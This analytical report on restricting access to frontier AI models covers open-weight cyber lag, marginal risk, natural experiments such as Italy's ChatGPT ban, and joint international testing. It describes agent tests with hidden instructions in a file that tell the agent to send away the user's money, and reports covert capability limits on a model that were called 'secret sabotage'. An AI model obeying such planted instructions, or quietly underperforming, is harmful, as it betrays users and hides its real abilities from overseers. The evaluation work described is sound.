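Later estimates used the newer GLM-5.3. NIST estimated that it lagged by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI's estimate was longer.

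| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last two estimates differ by at least two months for the same model, so the choice of tests matters about as much as the change since 2025. Governments should plan for a range of roughly four to seven months and should not assume the lag is steadily shrinking.

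If the measured gap reflects real attacks, a restriction may give defenders a head start of several months, but those who get access late have less time. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The European bodies that waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview therefore lost about half of that head start.

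The gap in average performance may not reflect real attacks very well. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models on average, yet it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could retry freely would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. AISI estimates that a full range run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a weaker model that allows many attempts may be good enough for some attackers. In a defended network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody, which The Last Ones does not penalize.

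The lag probably also varies with the type of attack. The security firm Irregular thinks closed models lead less in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation going (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Tests by the evaluation company Vals fit this view. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, where the models had to move from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

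A head start also helps only if fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders who spend four months finding flaws and then take weeks to distribute the published fixes may show attackers which flaws to exploit.

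The lag is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of restricting access than a measure of it, because a restriction helps only against attackers who would otherwise have used the model. If the safeguards on a public version would have stopped most of them, restricting access adds little. By July, four closed models that were already public had also completed The Last Ones in tests. But if the public version's safeguards were easy to get around, the benefit could be nearly as large as the lag.

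### Harm beyond what other tools allow

Marginal risk, the added harm that NTIA focused on, also depends on which other models are available. Anthropic relied on this point in June when it argued that eight other models could write the exploit code that had worried the Commerce Department.

Suppose 10% of novice attackers succeed at some attack with existing tools, and 20% would succeed with a new open-weight model. Releasing the model would add 10 percentage points to the success rate. If a rival first releases a model that raises the rate to 18%, the same release would add only two points, so the estimate of its marginal risk falls by four fifths. GLM-5.3 probably weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview in a similar way. In April, attackers without access to Mythos Preview had no open-weight substitute, but by September they had one that did almost as well in Anthropic's tests.

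Small marginal risks can add up across developers. If five companies in turn release models that each raise the success rate of misuse attempts by two percentage points, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Governments should therefore track the total change since a fixed date as well as the change from each release.

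Researchers also need to be careful about which tools they count as already available to attackers. For a permanent release of model weights, the safer comparison is with tools that nobody can withdraw. A company might justify the release by pointing to a rival's hosted model with similar abilities, but the rival could strengthen its filters or withdraw that model the next day, and the released weights would remain. The comparison also depends on the attacker. A state agency may have good tools of its own and the hardware to run a large model, while a teenager probably has neither.

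Each estimate of marginal risk should therefore include its date and list the tools compared. Researchers can then update the estimate when another strong model appears, starting with the quick tests.

### Comparing access options for one model

Very little evidence compares access options for the same model. AISI's ranges and the estimates of the open-weight lag compare different models. Hong and colleagues compared access to models with no access. Safeguard tests can hold the model constant, but they usually leave out the people who would use it. One paper that Mediafax mentions second-hand compares firms with and without Mythos Preview, but it counts the flaws that firms disclosed, which measures a benefit to defenders rather than misuse.

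A trial on a cyber range could fill some of the gap. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers one of four kinds of access to a model: a public chat service with filters, a fine-tuning service, the version with fewer safeguards that vetted firms get, or the weights. A fifth group would use the best model that anyone can already download, so that the trial also measured marginal risk. Everyone would attack the same simulated network, which would not be connected to the internet.

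The main outcome should be the number of steps each person completes, since very few novices may reach the end. If that number had a standard deviation of six steps, a study with about 63 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-step difference between two groups. The researchers could also let the developer's misuse team monitor the hosted accounts as usual, without telling it which ones belonged to volunteers, and record how long the team took to notice them. That would show how much protection monitoring adds, which tests of a filter alone can't measure.

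Developers may be unwilling to hand over the weights of a closed model for a trial. A government institute could start with an open-weight model instead. It could run the model on its own servers, add filters and a fine-tuning service, and give only some volunteers the weights. The institute's filters would probably be worse than a leading company's, and the model would be some months behind the frontier. But the institute wouldn't need permission from a developer or its home government, and neither could withdraw the model halfway through the trial.

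## Measuring benefits and the cost of exclusion

Benefits are hard to measure with a trial, because people who work with a model every day may refuse to give it up. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20% in early 2025, and it started a larger trial that August. Many developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable. Those who declined probably included many who gained the most from AI, which would make the tools look less useful than they are.

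When a government or company withholds a model from a whole country, it creates a comparison group that researchers don't have to recruit, which economists call a natural experiment. Uneven access is unfair to the people excluded, but it may provide the best available evidence of the benefits they are missing.

### Comparing changes in two countries

Suppose hospitals in one country get a model that helps them repair software, and hospitals in another do not. These invented figures show the average number of days a hospital takes to patch a serious flaw.

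| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with access | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Country without access | 32 | 29 | −3 |

The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second country's change from the first country's. The estimate is (20 − 30) − (29 − 32) = −7, so access cut patching time by seven days. Looking only at the first country would give ten days, which includes improvements that were happening anyway. Comparing the two countries only afterwards would give nine days, which includes the two-day lead the first country already had.

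The method assumes that without the model, both countries would have improved by the same number of days. Suppose that in the six months before access, the first country's average had fallen from 34 days to 30 and the second's from 33 to 32. The first country was already improving by three days more than the second. If that difference had continued, only four of the seven days would be due to the model. This could easily happen, because companies and governments tend to give a model first to organisations with good security teams. Researchers can check for such a difference if they have data from several earlier periods, though two countries that improved at the same rate in the past can still diverge for another reason, such as a new law.

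The estimate also goes wrong if the model affects the excluded country. Suppose software makers in the first country use the model to write fixes that are easier to install, which saves hospitals everywhere two days. Without the model, both countries would have improved by only one day, so the model really saved the first country nine days. The figure of seven still measures the cost of exclusion, which is what the second country lost by not having the model while its neighbour did.

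Spillovers can also be harmful. Attackers can study published fixes to learn which flaws to exploit, and hospitals without the model may fall behind as the number of alerts grows. If these effects had added two days to the second country's average, the model would have saved the first country only five days, and the other two days of the difference between the countries would be harm to the second.

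The average patching time can mislead because it includes only flaws that somebody has patched. Suppose a hospital still takes 30 days to patch each of 30 old flaws, but the model finds 20 easy flaws that staff patch in five days each. The average falls to 20 days even though the hospital patches the old flaws no faster. Counting only publicly known flaws, as in the six-country hospital study, avoids this.

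A reliable estimate would let governments quantify the effect of delaying access. If a hospital faces 40 serious flaws a month and the model saves seven days on each, a two-month delay adds 2 × 40 × 7 = 560 days of exposure, summed over all the flaws. Governments could compare that with the unauthorised use that the delay prevents.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks and created an early natural experiment in losing access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

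That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software for others to install, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these developers normally published a release on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for developers without an organisation. The result is weak evidence, because eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the ban had no effect.

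Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by about 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, which do the same thing but are harder to block, rose by about 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that developers lost time because they were setting up these tools, not because they lacked ChatGPT. But their data on circumvention covers the whole country, so they can't tell whether the developers who stopped publishing releases were the ones installing VPNs.

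The economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed over 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison. It found that the ban had no significant overall effect on output, except that Italian developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners couldn't spot them. The same comparison showed nothing unusual in the week before the ban or before Easter 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

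*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) objects that a few days is too short to capture how people develop software. It covers 16 weeks of activity and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners.

| Study | Compared with Italy | Period | Overall effect of the ban | Less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | About two weeks | Releases down by half for two days, in one group | Older accounts drove the fall |
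| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | None, except fewer issues closed | More output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Some of the conflict could come from how the studies measure activity. The 2024 paper records whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much they did, so developers could have worked on as many days as usual but done less. That doesn't explain why beginners did better in one study and worse in the other. The studies also define beginners differently, as the newer half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. Nobody seems to have rerun both analyses on the same data, which would be an easy way to find out why the results differ.

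The two teams even disagree about what Italians could use instead. Bonabi and colleagues say no other general-purpose chatbot was available in the countries they studied, while Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard were available. Both teams agree that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working.

VPN use makes the measured effect of a ban smaller than the effect of losing the tool. If 30% of Italian developers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 9% among those who lost it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, but searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, so this is a poor test. A government should use the 6.4% figure to estimate the effect of a ban, which includes circumvention, and a figure adjusted for VPN use to estimate the value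 of access.

### The restrictions of 2026 as natural experiments

In the June suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off for everybody. Unlike the smaller Italian ban, the suspension left no country with access that could serve as a comparison, but researchers can still compare people who had been using the model with people who had not.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used GitHub data to study whether access to Fable 5 helped developers get more work done. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped write a change, so Hua could identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, and never used Fable 5. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes accepted into a project within seven days. This share was 1.4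 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the study found no clear effect.

This result is weaker evidence of no benefit than it looks. Nearly 93% of the Fable 5 group's changes were accepted before the model came out, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of changes, developers accepted 95% themselves, so the measure mostly reflects whether they thought they were finished. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had the model. The true effect should be zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points. That estimate wasn't statistically significant either, but it suggests that the study could not reliably detect an effect as small as 1.4 points.

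The developers also lost very little. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot but kept every other Claude model running, and most of Hua's Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8. The study therefore measures the difference between the best model and the second-best, over three days before the suspension and two weeks after it. Hua thinks the older model could already do most of what developers ask for, which is plausible for everyday coding. That may not hold for finding obscure flaws in a hospital's network, which is closer to what Mythos 5 users lost.

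Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back before Anthropic's foreign partners did, so researchers could compare the two groups from 26 June. But the US government chose organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and these probably differ from the foreign partners in many ways. A gap of a few days or weeks is also short compared with the time a repair takes, which can be a month.

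Australia's wait for the earlier Mythos Preview is more promising. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, says the delay was two months, about as long as European bodies waited. The centre also noted that the White House was controlling access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, starting with a small number of approved American organisations. A researcher who had the access dates and the lists of organisations with access could use each of these delays to study the effects of exclusion.

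Spillovers are the main difficulty. Project Glasswing's first partners included companies whose software is used worldwide, so Australians received many of the fixes without having the model. Researchers could partly separate the benefit of having the model from the benefit of shared fixes by comparing different kinds of software. Suppose that during the delay, patching times improved by eight days more in America than in Australia for systems that each country had built for itself, such as a state payroll system, but by only two days more for shared software such as web browsers. The eight-day difference would be closer to the value of having the model, and the six-day gap between the two figures would suggest how much of that value spread through shared fixes.

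No published study seems to have compared countries during the 2026 restrictions. Some data will exist because national cyber agencies scan for open flaws, but they may not have kept comparable records from before April. Governments could learn much more from the next delay if the first places were assigned by lottery whenever more hospitals qualify for a model than the company can support at once. A lottery would make it unlikely that the early hospitals were the ones already improving fastest.

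### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Most public evidence on defensive gains consists of counts of flaws, with no comparison group. These counts are still useful if it is clear which stage each one describes. A model flags a possible flaw, someone confirms it and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, and users are protected only once they install it.

Anthropic keeps a public tally of what its models have found in open-source software. The table combines three snapshots of this tally from the security project Openwall (2026) and the security company VulnCheck.

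| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Recorded as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of that number. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives "less than 0.5%", which is slightly off.) The 4% in the table is a fairer measure of how often a reported flaw gets fixed, because nobody has checked most of the flagged flaws. In October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by hand.

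That share is still low, and it's not obvious why. Anthropic points out that software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so public records lag behind discoveries. This was a good explanation in May but is less convincing for the autumn. In September, VulnCheck counted 2,096 flaws that maintainers knew about and had not fixed, and two months later the tally included only 15 more fixes.

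Overloaded maintainers are a likelier cause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* says that some had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. It also says that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, but at that point maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it has the same problem as the hospital's average above.

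The quality of the reports matters too. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the flaws it has checked are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. One project isn't enough to establish how accurate the reports are overall, but every false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real one.

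VulnCheck's tally also leaves out many successful repairs. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the tally doesn't cover flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla alone reportedly fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than the whole tally. The tally is therefore good evidence that volunteers who maintain free software are struggling, but weak evidence about Glasswing as a whole. After the May update, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its numbers without releasing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Outsiders still can't check most of the partners' results.

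Estimating how many attacks the fixes prevented is even harder. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the other 440 before attackers could exploit them, or attackers might have ignored those flaws even if they had stayed unfixed.

In Britain, two government pilots of advanced AI models found over 1,000 possible flaws, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October, and officials were trying to speed up the repairs, according to NDTV Profit. He gave no number for flaws confirmed or fixed. About 940 would be real if the British reports were as accurate as Anthropic claims its own are, and about 440 if they were like the ones Stenberg examined. Narayan also reported faster patching of government systems, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much AI contributed, if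 at all.

How much an excluded country loses depends on the kind of repair a model produces. Australians and Europeans got the Firefox fixes as soon as they updated their browsers, but they didn't benefit when, according to Anthropic, the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Excluded countries mostly miss out on direct help like the bank's and on repairs to systems that only one country uses.

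Exclusion may do only modest harm for now. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, argue that most successful break-ins still result from basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital that takes months to install known fixes has little use for a model that finds new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the harm to grow as models improve, and they point out that users in allied countries who lost access in June had no contractual remedy. A hospital that has reorganised its security around a model could be worse off after losing it than one that never had it.

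### Who gains and who goes without

A country can have access to a model that few of its people use. When Fable 5 came back in July, the developers in Hua's study used it for only 27% of the changes that named a model, compared with 82% before the suspension. Usage data by country would let researchers account for this. If half of the hospitals with access used the model and the others gained nothing, the average seven-day improvement in the earlier example would mean an average of 14 days at the hospitals that used it. Usage data could also help researchers study the effects of the June suspension, even though it affected every country. If people in Singapore used Fable 5 four times as much as people in Portugal, losing it should have done more damage in Singapore. The test would be weak in this case, because nobody had used the model for more than three days.

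The developers hold this data, and how governments could obtain it is a separate problem. The data also has errors. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a French server in 2023 would have looked like a French user. If 20 out of 100 Italian users did this, the records would show Italy losing all 100 and France gaining 20, although only 80 people had stopped using ChatGPT. Dividing the lost output by the recorded drop in Italian use would then understate each user's loss.

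What people do with a model is a better measure of its benefit than how often they log in. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines records of AI use with data on the work of more than 100,000 developers. It finds that the newest coding agents raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by about 30%. A government that valued access by counting code changes would overstate the gain in finished software several times over.

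National averages also don't show who a restriction harms most. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban, and that smaller and younger companies' shares suffered more. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have feared a much longer ban. But if the pattern is real, a restriction could protect large, established firms from new competitors.

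Kembery and colleagues warned that language may divide people in a similar way, but no study seems to have examined how a particular access decision affected speakers of languages with little training data. Researchers could compare languages instead of countries. Suppose a model answers 90% of a Kenyan clinic's questions correctly in English and 60% in Luo. The developer then allows fine-tuning, a local university trains the model on Luo, and a year later the scores are 91% in English and 75% in Luo. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 1-point gain in English from the 15-point gain in Luo, which gives a gain of 14 percentage points.

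Unlike the estimate in the hospital example, this one may overstate the effect of fine-tuning. English was already near the top of the scale, so if the developer also improved the model that year, Luo had more room to gain. Some of the 14 points might have come without fine-tuning. A better comparison than English would be another language with little training data that started at around 60% and that nobody fine-tuned.

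### Safety research that never happened

Restrictions can also prevent research on the models themselves, and nobody publishes a list of the studies they abandoned. The size of the loss depends on why the researchers needed the model. A researcher who uses Fable 5 to write analysis code can switch to Opus 4.8 and may hardly notice, but a suspension stops a study of whether Fable 5 behaves differently when it is being tested, because no other model can be substituted.

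An early dispute over Fable 5 showed that researchers can lose access without being told. Anthropic had limited how well the model helped with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, because it worried about AI speeding up its own development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage on these limits from Anthropic's documentation. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic retreated from the hidden limits the day after the release, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

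Although the limits did not target safety research, safety researchers also train models, and one who got poor help might have blamed the method when the limits were the cause. Hidden limits also distort comparisons, because a study would count these researchers as having full access. If their work progressed no faster than that of colleagues without the model, the study would wrongly find that access makes no difference.

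National AI institutes could start measuring the research lost to access restrictions cheaply by keeping a log of planned projects. For each project, they would record which model and access style it needed, and whether the team finished, switched models, waited or gave up. Teams whose model stayed available would serve as the comparison group, since researchers also abandon projects for other reasons. If 30% of projects fail among teams that kept their model and 50% fail among teams that lost it, the restriction probably stopped about a fifth of the second group's projects. The log would have to start before the next restriction, because afterwards people tend to blame the restriction for projects that were already in trouble.

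## Running one study in several countries

Governments can combine results from several countries only if the differences between those results are real and don't come from how each country measured. The Network has run three joint exercises to learn how to make results comparable. Each one revealed problems that would have misled anyone who compared the national figures directly. The exercises tested AI models, not access decisions, but they show what goes wrong when government institutes run one study together.

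### November 2024: one model, three scores

The first exercise tested whether three institutes would get the same results from the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. All three ran a test of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension, and the American institute also ran a test in 14 languages.

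American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on mathematics and got scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. A model that solves a problem but runs out of space before writing the answer gets no credit. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

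The reading scores differed even more, at 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British, but not because of a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

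Either kind of difference could invalidate a study of access. Suppose the British team had tested a model through a chat service and the American team had tested a fine-tuned version. Even if fine-tuning had no effect, it would have appeared to raise these reading scores by nine points.

### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore ran two open-weight models in all ten languages. Another language model, called a judge, marked the responses, and then each institute had people mark them in one to three languages.

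The human markers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on at most 5% in four of the ten languages. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. If a country had relied on the judge, the accuracy of its result would therefore have depended on its language.

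National law also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's team marked the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would breach the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was legal. Studies of downstream effects will have the same problem with incidents, because a data leak that a hospital must report in one country may not count as an incident in another.

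### July 2025: agents that commit fraud or leak secrets

The third exercise, which the Network presented in Vancouver, tested agents (AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task). The same nine participants took part as in February. They wanted to learn how to test agents, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) stresses that they were not trying to rank models.

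Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send away the user's money. In a third kind, the request was ambiguous or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of them contains a password. France and Kenya contributed tasks, six countries translated the material and marked the results, and Singapore ran the main tests.

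UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages for this strand. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 156 tasks and 132 tools per language, so the totals mostly count the same items nine times and overstate the amount of evidence. Each agent attempted each task only once per language. The better agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average. With 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about eight points either way, and many of the gaps between languages are no larger than that.

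Using the same tasks everywhere helps because researchers can pair the results for each task. South Korea's team compared 239 English results with their Korean counterparts. In 50 pairs the agent passed only in English, and in nine it passed only in Korean. If language made no difference, those 59 pairs would split roughly evenly, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Pairing doesn't remove differences between the people marking the tasks, however. Japan reports a 28% pass rate for one agent on the ambiguous tasks in English, and Australia reports 12%, apparently from the same runs. There were 25 such tasks, so the 16-point gap could come from markers disagreeing about four of them.

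A low rate of harm can also result from a model's lack of ability. One agent did about eight points better on leak tasks in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspects that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools failed more often in that language. If so, a more capable model could be more dangerous to Farsi speakers, and a government that took the result as proof of strong safeguards would be wrong.

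### Why model judges don't solve the problem

Human marking is slow, so the institutes also tried two judge models. One differed from the human markers on about 23% of results on average, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The other differed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human markers, so their errors would not cancel out in a comparison between countries.

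Using a judge instead of human markers can even reverse a comparison between languages. In Japan's analysis of the ambiguous tasks, a judge passed one agent 72% of the time in English and 48% in Japanese, while human markers passed it 28% of the time in English and 35% in Japanese. The agent therefore looked much safer in English according to the judge, but slightly safer in Japanese according to the human markers.

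Researchers can correct a judge's pass rate by having people mark a random sample of the results. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 results. People then mark 100 of them and pass 45, while the judge passed 62 of the same 100. The judge was 17 percentage points too lenient in the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 60 − 17 = 43%.

This removes the bias, but a judge this poor saves very little work. If it disagrees with people on 23 of the 100 results, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with about 5 for the human marks alone. If the judge disagreed on only 5%, the standard error would fall to about 2.7 points, and the judge would be worth using. Each country needs its own human-marked sample, because a correction based on English results could make the Mandarin results worse.

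### The cyber tests

The UK led the cyber strand. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks of hacking puzzles. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The three testing sites first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each site then changed different settings, such as the instructions, the tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

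The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. Model E solved around two thirds of the puzzles on Intercode, the easier benchmark, and about a tenth of those on Cybench. Two countries that chose different benchmarks could therefore report very different abilities for the same model.

Software faults were the most serious problem for comparisons. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, and found them in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

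By a rough calculation, faults could reverse the order of two models. In one set of Intercode runs, model E solved about 68% of the puzzles and model F about 57%. If every attempt with a fault would otherwise have succeeded, model E would have scored about 72% and model F about 74%. This assumption is extreme, because the puzzles were still solvable and a keyword search also catches harmless errors. But if one country had worse faults than another, that could easily create a gap of several points between their results.

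Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million, by contrast, produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. Two countries using these two limits could therefore have compared their results for these models. This won't hold for every model, because the length limit did matter in the 2024 mathematics test and newer agents can make good use of far larger token budgets.

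Institutes can check this from their logs without running the models again. If a successful attempt used 800,000 tokens, it would have succeeded under a limit of 1 million and failed under one of 500,000. The institutes used this method to estimate success rates at many lower limits and found that success rates levelled off before the limit reached 1 million. The method cannot predict how a model would perform with a higher limit than it had, so at least one site has to test that directly.

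Two models are too few to show whether these findings apply to other models. Seah and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty stayed large despite the ten attempts per puzzle. Running ten attempts instead of five hardly reduced it, probably because extra attempts only give more information about the same puzzles. A future study would do better to spend the money on more puzzles.

The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, although the cyber strand used an American version of Cybench. It remained a member of the Network, and CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, 2026). Because it did not take part in the exercises, nobody has tested whether American results on agents would match those of other countries, and the United States is the country most likely to have early access to a new model.

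### A procedure for a joint study

In its July 2026 guidance on automated tests, the Network (also known as NAAIMES) recommends always scoring answers the same way. Evaluators may adapt the instructions to each model to find out the best it can do, but they should hold them constant when comparing the effect of particular instructions. In 2024 the three institutes used different reading instructions to explore how this affected the scores, so the gaps between their scores are not evidence of differences between countries.

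The guidance and the exercises together suggest a procedure for studying access. Suppose Britain, Kenya and South Korea want to run the trial described earlier, in which volunteers with different kinds of access to a model attack a simulated network.

The three countries should first agree on the question and the analysis, and publish both. NAAIMES recommends approving the experiments and a draft of the results report before evaluators set up the model. The draft would leave blanks for the numbers, which forces the countries to settle what they will count. They also need to agree on a rule for attempts spoiled by software faults before they see the results. Otherwise, each could choose the rule that favours the access option it already prefers, and models E and F show that this choice might decide the outcome.

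Next, all three should score the same 50 recorded attempts, so any disagreement must come from the scoring. They can then rewrite unclear rules before the trial starts, when the rules are still easy to change.

Each country then runs the same baseline, such as a public chat service with filters, and records the model version, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards are on. NAAIMES warns that a model's abilities may differ between hosts, for instance because one has compressed the weights to save money. If the countries tune their instructions on some of the tasks, they should all set aside the same separate tasks for the final results. Otherwise, a country that borrows its partner's instructions could report results on the same tasks the partner used to tune them.

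After the baseline, each site changes one thing. These invented figures show the average number of steps that volunteers complete.

| Site | Baseline: filtered chat | Option tested | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | Fine-tuning | 13 | 3 |
| Kenya | 8 | Fewer safeguards | 12 | 4 |
| South Korea | 12 | Weights | 14 | 2 |

South Korea's volunteers scored highest, but they were better to begin with. Measured against the baseline, access to the weights helped them less than the other options helped volunteers elsewhere. However, Kenya's volunteers might have gained more from any option, perhaps because they had more to learn. Testing a different setting at each site works well for software, because a model behaves much the same in Nairobi as in Seoul, but volunteers differ between countries. At least two countries should therefore test each option, and every country should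 test all of them if they can afford it.

After translating the instructions, each country should check the language and have somebody complete every task from start to finish to confirm that it is still possible. In the third exercise, some tasks failed because the translators had changed a name in the task but left it in English in the tool. Countries may also need to replace local details. For the Hindi tasks, Singapore's team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

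While the trial runs, researchers should read a sample of transcripts from every site. The sample should include some successes, since a volunteer may have finished early because a network fault let them skip ten steps. It helps if each country's team reads another's transcripts, since a team can easily stop noticing the oddities of its own system.

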